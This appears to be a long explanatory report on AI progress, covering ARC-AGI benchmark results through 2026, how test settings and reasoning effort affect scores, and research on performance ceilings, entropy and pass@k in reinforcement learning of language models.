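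Scores on ARC-AGI rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In a 2025 talk, Chollet estimated that developers had scaled up pretraining about 50,000-fold over the life of the benchmark. GPT-4.5 scored about 10% despite the extra compute.

Smaller systems did better in the meantime. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles with a hand-written program that searched through combinations of simple grid operations. By the end of 2024 the best contest entry had reached 55.5%, using a modest-sized neural network that trained further on variations of each new puzzle's examples before answering. Both systems searched or learned during the test, which a base model answering in one go cannot do.

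In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the compute limit set by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark. With 172 times as much compute it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 puzzles kept private to check for overfitting, meaning success that depends on having seen similar material. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, which are intended for training. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April used less compute and scored about 53% at its medium setting.

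Later models solve nearly all of the test's puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of models since June 2026, ten entries from three companies have the same score of 98.5%. This exact agreement suggests that the remaining errors come from a few faulty or ambiguous puzzles, so the test, rather than the models, probably causes this last plateau.

The years from 2020 to 2024 come closer to Khanh and Hoa's prediction than most of the earlier cases. Developers scaled pretraining enormously without changing its objective and gained a few points. A new kind of training then ended the plateau within months. But nothing suggests a Pareto trap, since the models did not have to get worse at anything before RL made them better. The results also don't show that base models had a fixed ceiling, because GPT-4.5 doubled GPT-4o's score.

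### ARC-AGI-2 and the price of a solution

ARC Prize released a second set in March 2025, in the same format but harder for AI. At first no public system scored above 5%, according to the company blog IntuitionLabs. The scores then rose as follows:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.2% |
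| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

Outside software also raised the scores of models that had already been trained. A start-up called Poetiq wrote a program that prompts a model for a solution, checks it and prompts the model to improve it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that with GPT-5.2 this program solved 75% of the public puzzles for under $8 per puzzle, about 15 percentage points above the previous best. Neither the model's weights nor its training changed. ARC Prize named 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" after programs of this kind.

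ARC Prize also runs a contest that rewards efficiency, limiting entries to $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each (ARC Prize, *Leaderboard*). The target for the grand prize was 85% on a private set (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). The best entry in 2025 reached 24%. ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and the researcher Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Chen's system ran on open-source AI without internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). By December, a small team could do for cents per puzzle what only the largest commercial models could do in June.

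Even very small networks can do well on ARC puzzles if their designers build in the puzzles' structure. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles, including altered copies of them. The network encodes each cell's position in two dimensions. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. GPT-3, with more than 2,000 times as many parameters, solved none of the puzzles it was given, though it had not been trained on ARC puzzles and was tested on a different set. The small network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, and it can only solve ARC puzzles. Faisal reports that another network, with 76 million parameters, has since scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

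### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100%

The third set, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small two-dimensional games. Players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves by pressing buttons and seeing what happens, and then plan how to win. People can solve every game, but according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

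The score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Under the launch rules, a level's score is the baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, one that needs three times as many gets 11%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues warned about this kind of scoring because it makes steady progress on a level look at first like no progress and then like a leap. People lose points too, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

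Progress was still abrupt. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring and Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. The table gives the scores that followed. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Some companies' models were also tested with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses long histories. The last column gives the highest score in ARC Prize's list, regardless of setup.

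| Release | Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures in the standard column from October onwards come from Faisal, who also confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its 100%.

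These gains are qualitative as well as numerical. Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

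A high score on ARC-AGI-2 does not guarantee a high score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists them at 2.55% and 72.44%. Different test setups may explain part of this 28-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

### What raised the scores

Developers changed the training, thinking time, practice material and test conditions at about the same time. They publish few experiments that separate the effects of these changes, though some comparisons come close.

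The test conditions are the easiest to isolate, because the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. After every action the official test software threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. (Some accounts give the starting point as 7.8%, but that score comes from a different set of games.)

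This was an engineering repair under the classification set out earlier, though critics could ask whether it was also an unfair advantage. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them along with the cost.

Test conditions cannot explain most of the rise over the year. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. If ARC Prize kept that setup constant, the model must have improved.

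Longer thinking is a form of scaling, and in ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, its effect depended heavily on the conditions.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | With adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

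In the standard setup, more thinking added 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because the model finished games in fewer moves. With the adapter, more thinking made almost no difference. One explanation is that extra thinking at each step partly makes up for lost memory. A researcher who saw only the standard results might have concluded that the model needed a larger thinking budget, when it mostly needed its own earlier notes.

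On the older puzzles, more thinking brought diminishing returns. Giving o3 172 times as much compute roughly halved its failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. ARC Prize reports that reasoning systems' scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

The winning entry in the 2026 contest's paper category, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, also uses memory. It gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

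Reasoning trained by RL is probably the largest cause of the gains on the first two sets. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's at predicting text. Yet GPT-5.2 solved over half of ARC-AGI-2, on which models without RL-trained reasoning had scored close to zero. RL changes both the objective and the source of training experience, so the gain came with a change in how the model learns. It also came with much more compute for RL and more thinking time, and OpenAI has not published a comparison that holds these two fixed. The causes are even harder to separate for the 2026 models, because pretraining improved as well.

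Training aimed at the puzzles themselves is the least visible cause. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize credits the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but Anthropic has not explained the gain. The article considers it plausible that Anthropic trained the model on similar games, with examples of useful actions, mistakes and recoveries, which is different from training on the test.

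Witness, a private benchmark of unpublished puzzle games kept by the researcher Guanghan Ning, gives some support to that suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although the test can't identify what data Anthropic used. If Ning is right, some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 comes from skill at games of that kind, which is narrower than the ability to learn any new game.

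According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, ARC Prize considers ARC-AGI-3 a limited test in closed environments and does not think that saturating it proves general intelligence. The foundation plans a fourth set for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### How plateau forecasts have fared

Forecasts of a lasting plateau have done badly. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The late-2024 reports of a plateau came weeks before o3. By contrast, in July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend line and projected that scores would saturate by the end of the year. With the adapter, they saturated in September. In the standard setup, the best model still misses almost a fifth of the available score, and the $700,000 grand prize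 for ARC-AGI-3 is unclaimed.

The pessimists were often right about the method they were judging. Base models did improve slowly on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4.5 did disappoint. But the pessimists mistook the limits of one method for the limits of the field, when developers could switch to another method, improve the old one or fix a test that was holding scores down. Khanh and Hoa's claim doesn't have this problem because it concerns a fixed regime. For the same reason, it does little to predict what AI developers will achieve, since they change regimes whenever they find a better one.

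The main disagreement now is about how soon AI will develop new training methods. Pachocki thinks that as early as 2027, AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining like the recent one in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If that happens, developers could use compute to find new methods, and a shortage of ideas would no longer limit what scale can do.

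Patel argued for a year and a half that models' weakness at learning on the job held back their usefulness, but now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still rejects the idea that current models can automate all office work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows development.

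The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In late November, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning rapid self-improvement that produces AI better than any human expert. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

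Even Erdil does not expect a plateau in the near term, and predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Those games would test the ability to learn unfamiliar rules far more widely than ARC-AGI-3 does, and nobody designed them with AI in mind.

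## Performance ceilings in reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably did more than anything else to raise scores on the first two ARC-AGI sets, and developers have since used far more compute for it. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. Researchers have had formulas for predicting the effect of extra compute in pretraining since 2020, but they had nothing comparable for RL until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). The researchers concluded that every training recipe approaches a performance ceiling, which can be estimated from the early part of a run.

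### A curve with a ceiling

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Within each run, Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed and trained for longer, going through the same problems repeatedly. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct attempts follows the curve

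R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

For illustration, suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 2 and the midpoint is 2,500 GPU-hours.

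| Compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20.0% | |
| 250 | 20.4% | 0.4 points |
| 2,500 | 40.0% | 19.6 points |
| 25,000 | 59.6% | 19.6 points |
| 250,000 | 60.0% | 0.4 points |

A tenfold increase in compute that ends at the midpoint raises the score as much as one that starts there, though the second uses ten times as much compute. The next tenfold increase adds almost nothing. The upper rows show only the shape of the formula, because real scores climb quickly in the first 1,500 GPU-hours and Khatri and colleagues exclude that period from their fits.

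Their longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest, with a ceiling of 0.645. According to this fit, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway mark and 98% by the end, so the second 50,000 GPU-hours added about a twentieth of that gain.

This ceiling applies to problems of the same kind as those used in training. A higher ceiling means the model solves such problems more reliably, which is not necessarily a qualitative gain. Whether RL also lets a model solve problems it could not solve before is a separate dispute.

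### What moved the ceiling

The starting recipe resembles GRPO, a common method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus the average score, and training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely. If success scores 1 and failure −1, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

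The attempts come from a slightly older version of the model, so the update weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model wrote it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, ignores a token once this ratio passes a set limit, while CISPO caps the weight but keeps learning from the token. Replacing DAPO with CISPO raised the early recipe's ceiling by a large margin. Increasing DAPO's limit first raised the ceiling, then lowered it.

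Numerical precision mattered for a related reason. One group of chips writes the attempts and another updates the model, and their software calculates slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are identical. If one gets 0.010 and the other 0.012, the ratio between them is 1.2 when it should be 1, and the update responds to a change that never happened. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit precision in the model's last layer on both groups of chips, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

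They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and varied its scale. The table groups these changes using the earlier classification. The margin of error for a ceiling, estimated from repeated runs, is about 0.02.

| Change | Class | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the last layer (early recipe) | Engineering repair | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Larger batch, from 768 attempts per update to the 2,048 setting | Scale | 0.610 | 0.645 |
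| Longer answers, from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 | Scale | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | Scale | 0.610 | 0.710 |

The change of loss function changes the regime because it alters the update rule. Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters at a time, overtook the smaller model with a sixth as much RL compute. Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

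Other choices mainly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over tokens and problems, how to rescale the advantages, and whether to penalise long answers or cut them off. Splitting a batch into more problems with fewer attempts each, or the reverse, made little difference to either speed or ceiling. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about the method for passing attempts to the trainer. They list it in their abstract among the choices that mainly affect speed, but write in an appendix that it shifts the ceiling.

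The effects of the loss function and precision also shrank on closer testing. Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another, even with the old loss function or the old precision. The early recipe had become unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit. Its ceiling of 0.52 was therefore extrapolated from a short run, and the method would have broken down before reaching it. The change in precision still helped the larger Scout model, so Khatri and colleagues kept it as a safeguard.

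The results on scale fit Khanh and Hoa's argument least well. Longer training reached a ceiling, as they predict for a fixed regime, but a larger batch, longer answers and a larger model each raised that ceiling with the same objective and update rule. The benefit of the larger batch was easy to miss in short runs, because it took about 10,900 GPU-hours to reach half its eventual gain, compared with 2,500 for the smaller batch. At 3,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put the smaller batch at 58% of its eventual gain and the larger at 10%, so a comparison at that stage would have favoured the smaller batch despite its lower ceiling.

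### The entropy account

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation of why a ceiling exists. Entropy, H, is again a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and a model with zero entropy always gives the same answer. Cui and colleagues found that entropy drops sharply early in RL and that performance stops improving as it runs out. They fitted the relationship

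R = −a·e^H + b,

where R is performance and a and b are constants for a given setting. The term e^H is the model's perplexity on its own answers, so performance rises in a straight line as perplexity falls towards 1, its lowest value. At zero entropy there is no more diversity to give up, and performance reaches its ceiling, b − a.

Two early measurements of a model's score and entropy are enough to forecast where its score will level off. Suppose a model scores 30.5% when its entropy is 0.5 and 39.5% after it falls to 0.3. Solving for the constants gives a of about 0.3 and b of about 0.8, so the score should level off at about 50%. The forecast can be made early because entropy and score change most at the start of training. In tests on eleven models with three RL algorithms, Cui and colleagues found that the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, used up 73% of the entropy and brought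 76% of the eventual gain.

They trace the fall to a covariance between a token's probability and its advantage. Tokens the model already favours tend to appear in successful answers, so training makes them even more likely. Their two remedies limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to this covariance. Clip-Cov limits the updates directly, and KL-Cov penalises the model for changing those tokens' probabilities too much. According to the *Recipe* documentation for verl, a software library used in RL, the remedies beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's gains were about 15% on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of competition problems.

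Both remedies change the update rule, so the account fits Khanh and Hoa's view that a fixed rule imposes a ceiling and a new rule can raise it. But the formula also implies that performance can't improve while entropy stays the same, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that it can. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a diversity bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then hovered around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. The model finished with higher accuracy than one trained without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then levelled off.

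The formula also predicts that performance should rise whenever entropy falls on every benchmark, which would give a rank correlation of −1. Jin and colleagues measured correlations ranging from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and most were weak. Entropy collapse may still be harmful, since it occurred alongside overconfidence in wrong answers, but the remaining entropy doesn't reliably indicate how much more a model can improve.

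Khatri and colleagues reached a similar view from their own runs, in which entropy fell almost identically with the small and large batches, yet the large batch did much better on outside tests at every stage. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that published findings conflict, with some researchers improving performance by preventing entropy collapse and others by reducing entropy.

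The proposed fixes have a mixed record. Jin and colleagues suggest giving less weight to tokens with positive advantages, which they identify as the main cause of the collapse. They also found that raising GRPO's upper clipping threshold, which limits how far the ratio can rise, from 0.2 to 0.28 was enough to make entropy rise during training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that no method it compares is best at every model size and on every measure. Clip-Cov had the highest average across five benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model. But when it was used to train a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered, because the model's answers had begun to run to the length limit without giving a result. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on and still scored 71.0%,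 against 77.2% for the best method.

### How well the data pin down a ceiling

Fitting a curve that has a ceiling always produces an estimate of that ceiling, so the choice of formula matters. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run. This put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74. Their own formula gave 0.645 with or without those hours, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. That is good evidence for a plateau in this run. Their other runs were much shorter, so the estimated ceilings for those depend more on the formula.

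Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a rival with no ceiling at all:

R(C) = R₀ + k·log(C/Cref),

where Cref is a reference amount of compute and k sets the gain from each multiplication of compute. On runs of 200 steps, the two formulas fitted almost equally well. The illustrative curve in the first table shows why. Between 1,250 and 5,000 GPU-hours it rises from 28% to 52%, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale stays within one percentage point of it throughout. At 10,000 GPU-hours the line predicts 64% and the curve 58%, and at 20,000 the gap is 17 points. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of RL, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range.

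Cheng and colleagues extended two runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, to test whether a line or a curve that levels off better predicted performance. A model trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely, while a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the curve predicted. The two runs differed only in their training problems, so a plateau with one mixture of problems is weak evidence of a plateau with another. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think the plateau usually lies far beyond what researchers with limited compute can reach. Their own runs were much shorter than the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, which lasted 7,400 steps.

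Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, met the same difficulty in chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, and trained a selection of them by RL on puzzles with known solutions. Across 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, performance after RL followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref),

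where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. A model with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL. A model that had seen more pretraining data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text.

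Shen and colleagues could not determine the ceilings of most models, because only the runs with 20 million parameters went on long enough to level off. Larger models would have needed about ten times as much RL compute per run. They also warn that their straight-line formula is a local approximation and not evidence of unlimited gains. In the ten runs that leveled off, the ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and was higher for models with lower pretraining loss. So the ceiling partly reflects the model that RL started from, and longer pretraining, which is a change of scale, can raise it.

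### Whether further scaling is affordable

Even without a ceiling, gains that depend on the logarithm of compute require ever larger increases in compute. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL scales so poorly that developers had nearly exhausted the gains it could provide at low cost. He compared RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses to think when answering. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised scores on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL, and the published results for o3 followed the same trend. A tenfold increase in RL therefore raised scores about as much as a threefold increase in thinking.

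Ord then estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take about 1,000 times as much thinking, and so about a million times as much RL. The estimate is sensitive to how much thinking is needed to match a given increase in training. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the training had about the same effect as 15 times the search, which would bring the RL figure closer to 50,000 times.

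Scaling up RL was cheap at first because it used little compute compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL adds only 9% to the total bill. Once the two cost the same, ten times as much RL makes the bill 5.5 times as large. Ord believed that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025 and that the other leading companies were close behind. Ord concluded that the main form of scaling left was to let models think longer, which developers would have to pay for with every answer, whereas they pay for training once.

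The argument is strongest against scaling RL alone with a fixed method. In that case, Khatri and colleagues' curve is even less encouraging than Ord's trend, because it flattens while Ord's continues indefinitely. But developers can also improve the method, and better recipes have reached higher pass rates with the same compute. Defenders of RL expect the money at stake to produce more such improvements. Sceptics answer that nobody can forecast inventions by extrapolating a trend, and that a better recipe is no evidence that compute alone would have been enough.

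Developers can also scale pretraining and RL together. In Shen and colleagues' chess models, it was best to increase both as the compute budget grew, with RL's share rising from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. If that held for large language models, RL would never need to grow a million-fold on its own. But the chess models are much smaller, and when Shen and colleagues left the largest size out of the fit, the predictions for it were the least accurate.

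Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which was reasonable in 2025 but not after OpenAI's pretraining losses fell sharply in 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 also climbed steeply over the following year, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown. But the climb doesn't refute Ord's estimate of how much RL compute improves performance, because pretraining, RL and thinking time all changed in the same period.

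## Problems the base model never solves

Researchers disagree about how far RL can raise a language model's scores and about whether it gives the model new strategies or only makes it use existing ones more often. In the second case, RL is an example of developmental stagnation. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts already has a way of solving it, even if its average score is poor.

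### Many attempts at the same problem

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares RL-trained models with their base models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

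| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. In 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the success rate on A to 60% and lowers the rate on B to zero, the average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 30%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

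On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, so lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. They also argue that the base model can already produce the RL-trained model's reasoning, but their analysis covers only 16 answers to each of two problems.

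Distillation, which trains a model on worked answers from a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve. That is a change of regime, because the training experience comes from a new source.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team whose base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and whose RL-trained model solved 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run, reasoning that more RL would bring no new abilities. The team acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that a different recipe for long training might have worked.

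Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that average pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve some new problems. RL often gives a model eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which makes at least one success in 256 attempts practically certain. More practice on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. In their runs, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

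### Longer training and wider sampling

Researchers at NVIDIA argued that RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve if training continues for long enough. Their method, ProRL, trains for thousands of steps on a broad mixture of tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) reports that ProRL expanded what a model could do on puzzles where the base model performed poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

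*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The paper reports average gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these are single-attempt scores, so they do not refute Yue and colleagues' findings. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, since the original model had failed even simple arithmetic by putting its answers in the wrong place. On several harder types of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress.

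When the researchers extended their first run unchanged, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply. The training penalised the model for straying from a reference copy of itself, and this penalty could dominate the updates. The researchers restored progress by replacing the reference with a recent copy and clearing the optimiser's memory. Over eight successive runs they also added data, penalised answers that failed to stop, and varied the number of attempts per problem. Several of these steps altered the objective, so the training as a whole combined greater scale with changes in method.

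In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a ProRL model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 attempts per problem made it worse at mathematics, but with 512 attempts it began to improve again. Making more attempts is a matter of scale, though the researchers also doubled the maximum length of answers, which may account for part of the gain.

Their explanation is that when most sampled attempts succeed, an update takes probability away from options the model did not sample, including correct ones. An option with a 1% chance has an 85% chance of going unsampled in 16 attempts, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. Yue and colleagues had seen a weaker version of this effect when raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 improved their model's pass@128, though the base model still overtook it eventually.

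Base models do not always outperform their trained versions when both get many attempts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested.

### Gains and losses on different tasks

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in a single study. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every question before and after 200 steps of RL.

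| Benchmark | Model and training problems | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen, mathematics | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen, mathematics | 23 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma, mathematics | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen, mathematics | 238 of 377 | 240 of 377 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Qwen, mathematics and code | 238 of 377 | 228 of 377 |
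| BoxNet (a puzzle task) | Qwen, mathematics | 34% | 51% |

The AIME differences are too small to mean much. Qwen's changes involve four questions, and three of them depend on one to three correct answers out of 1,024.

Some of the programming results are much clearer. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, the model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the same training raised successes from 0 to 74. A model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so RL may not have created the solution to the lamp problem, but it made that solution at least 25 times as frequent.

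Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen base model and 16 from a version trained on mathematics with RL. An AI model grouped the answers by strategy, whether or not they were correct. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the RL-trained model. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

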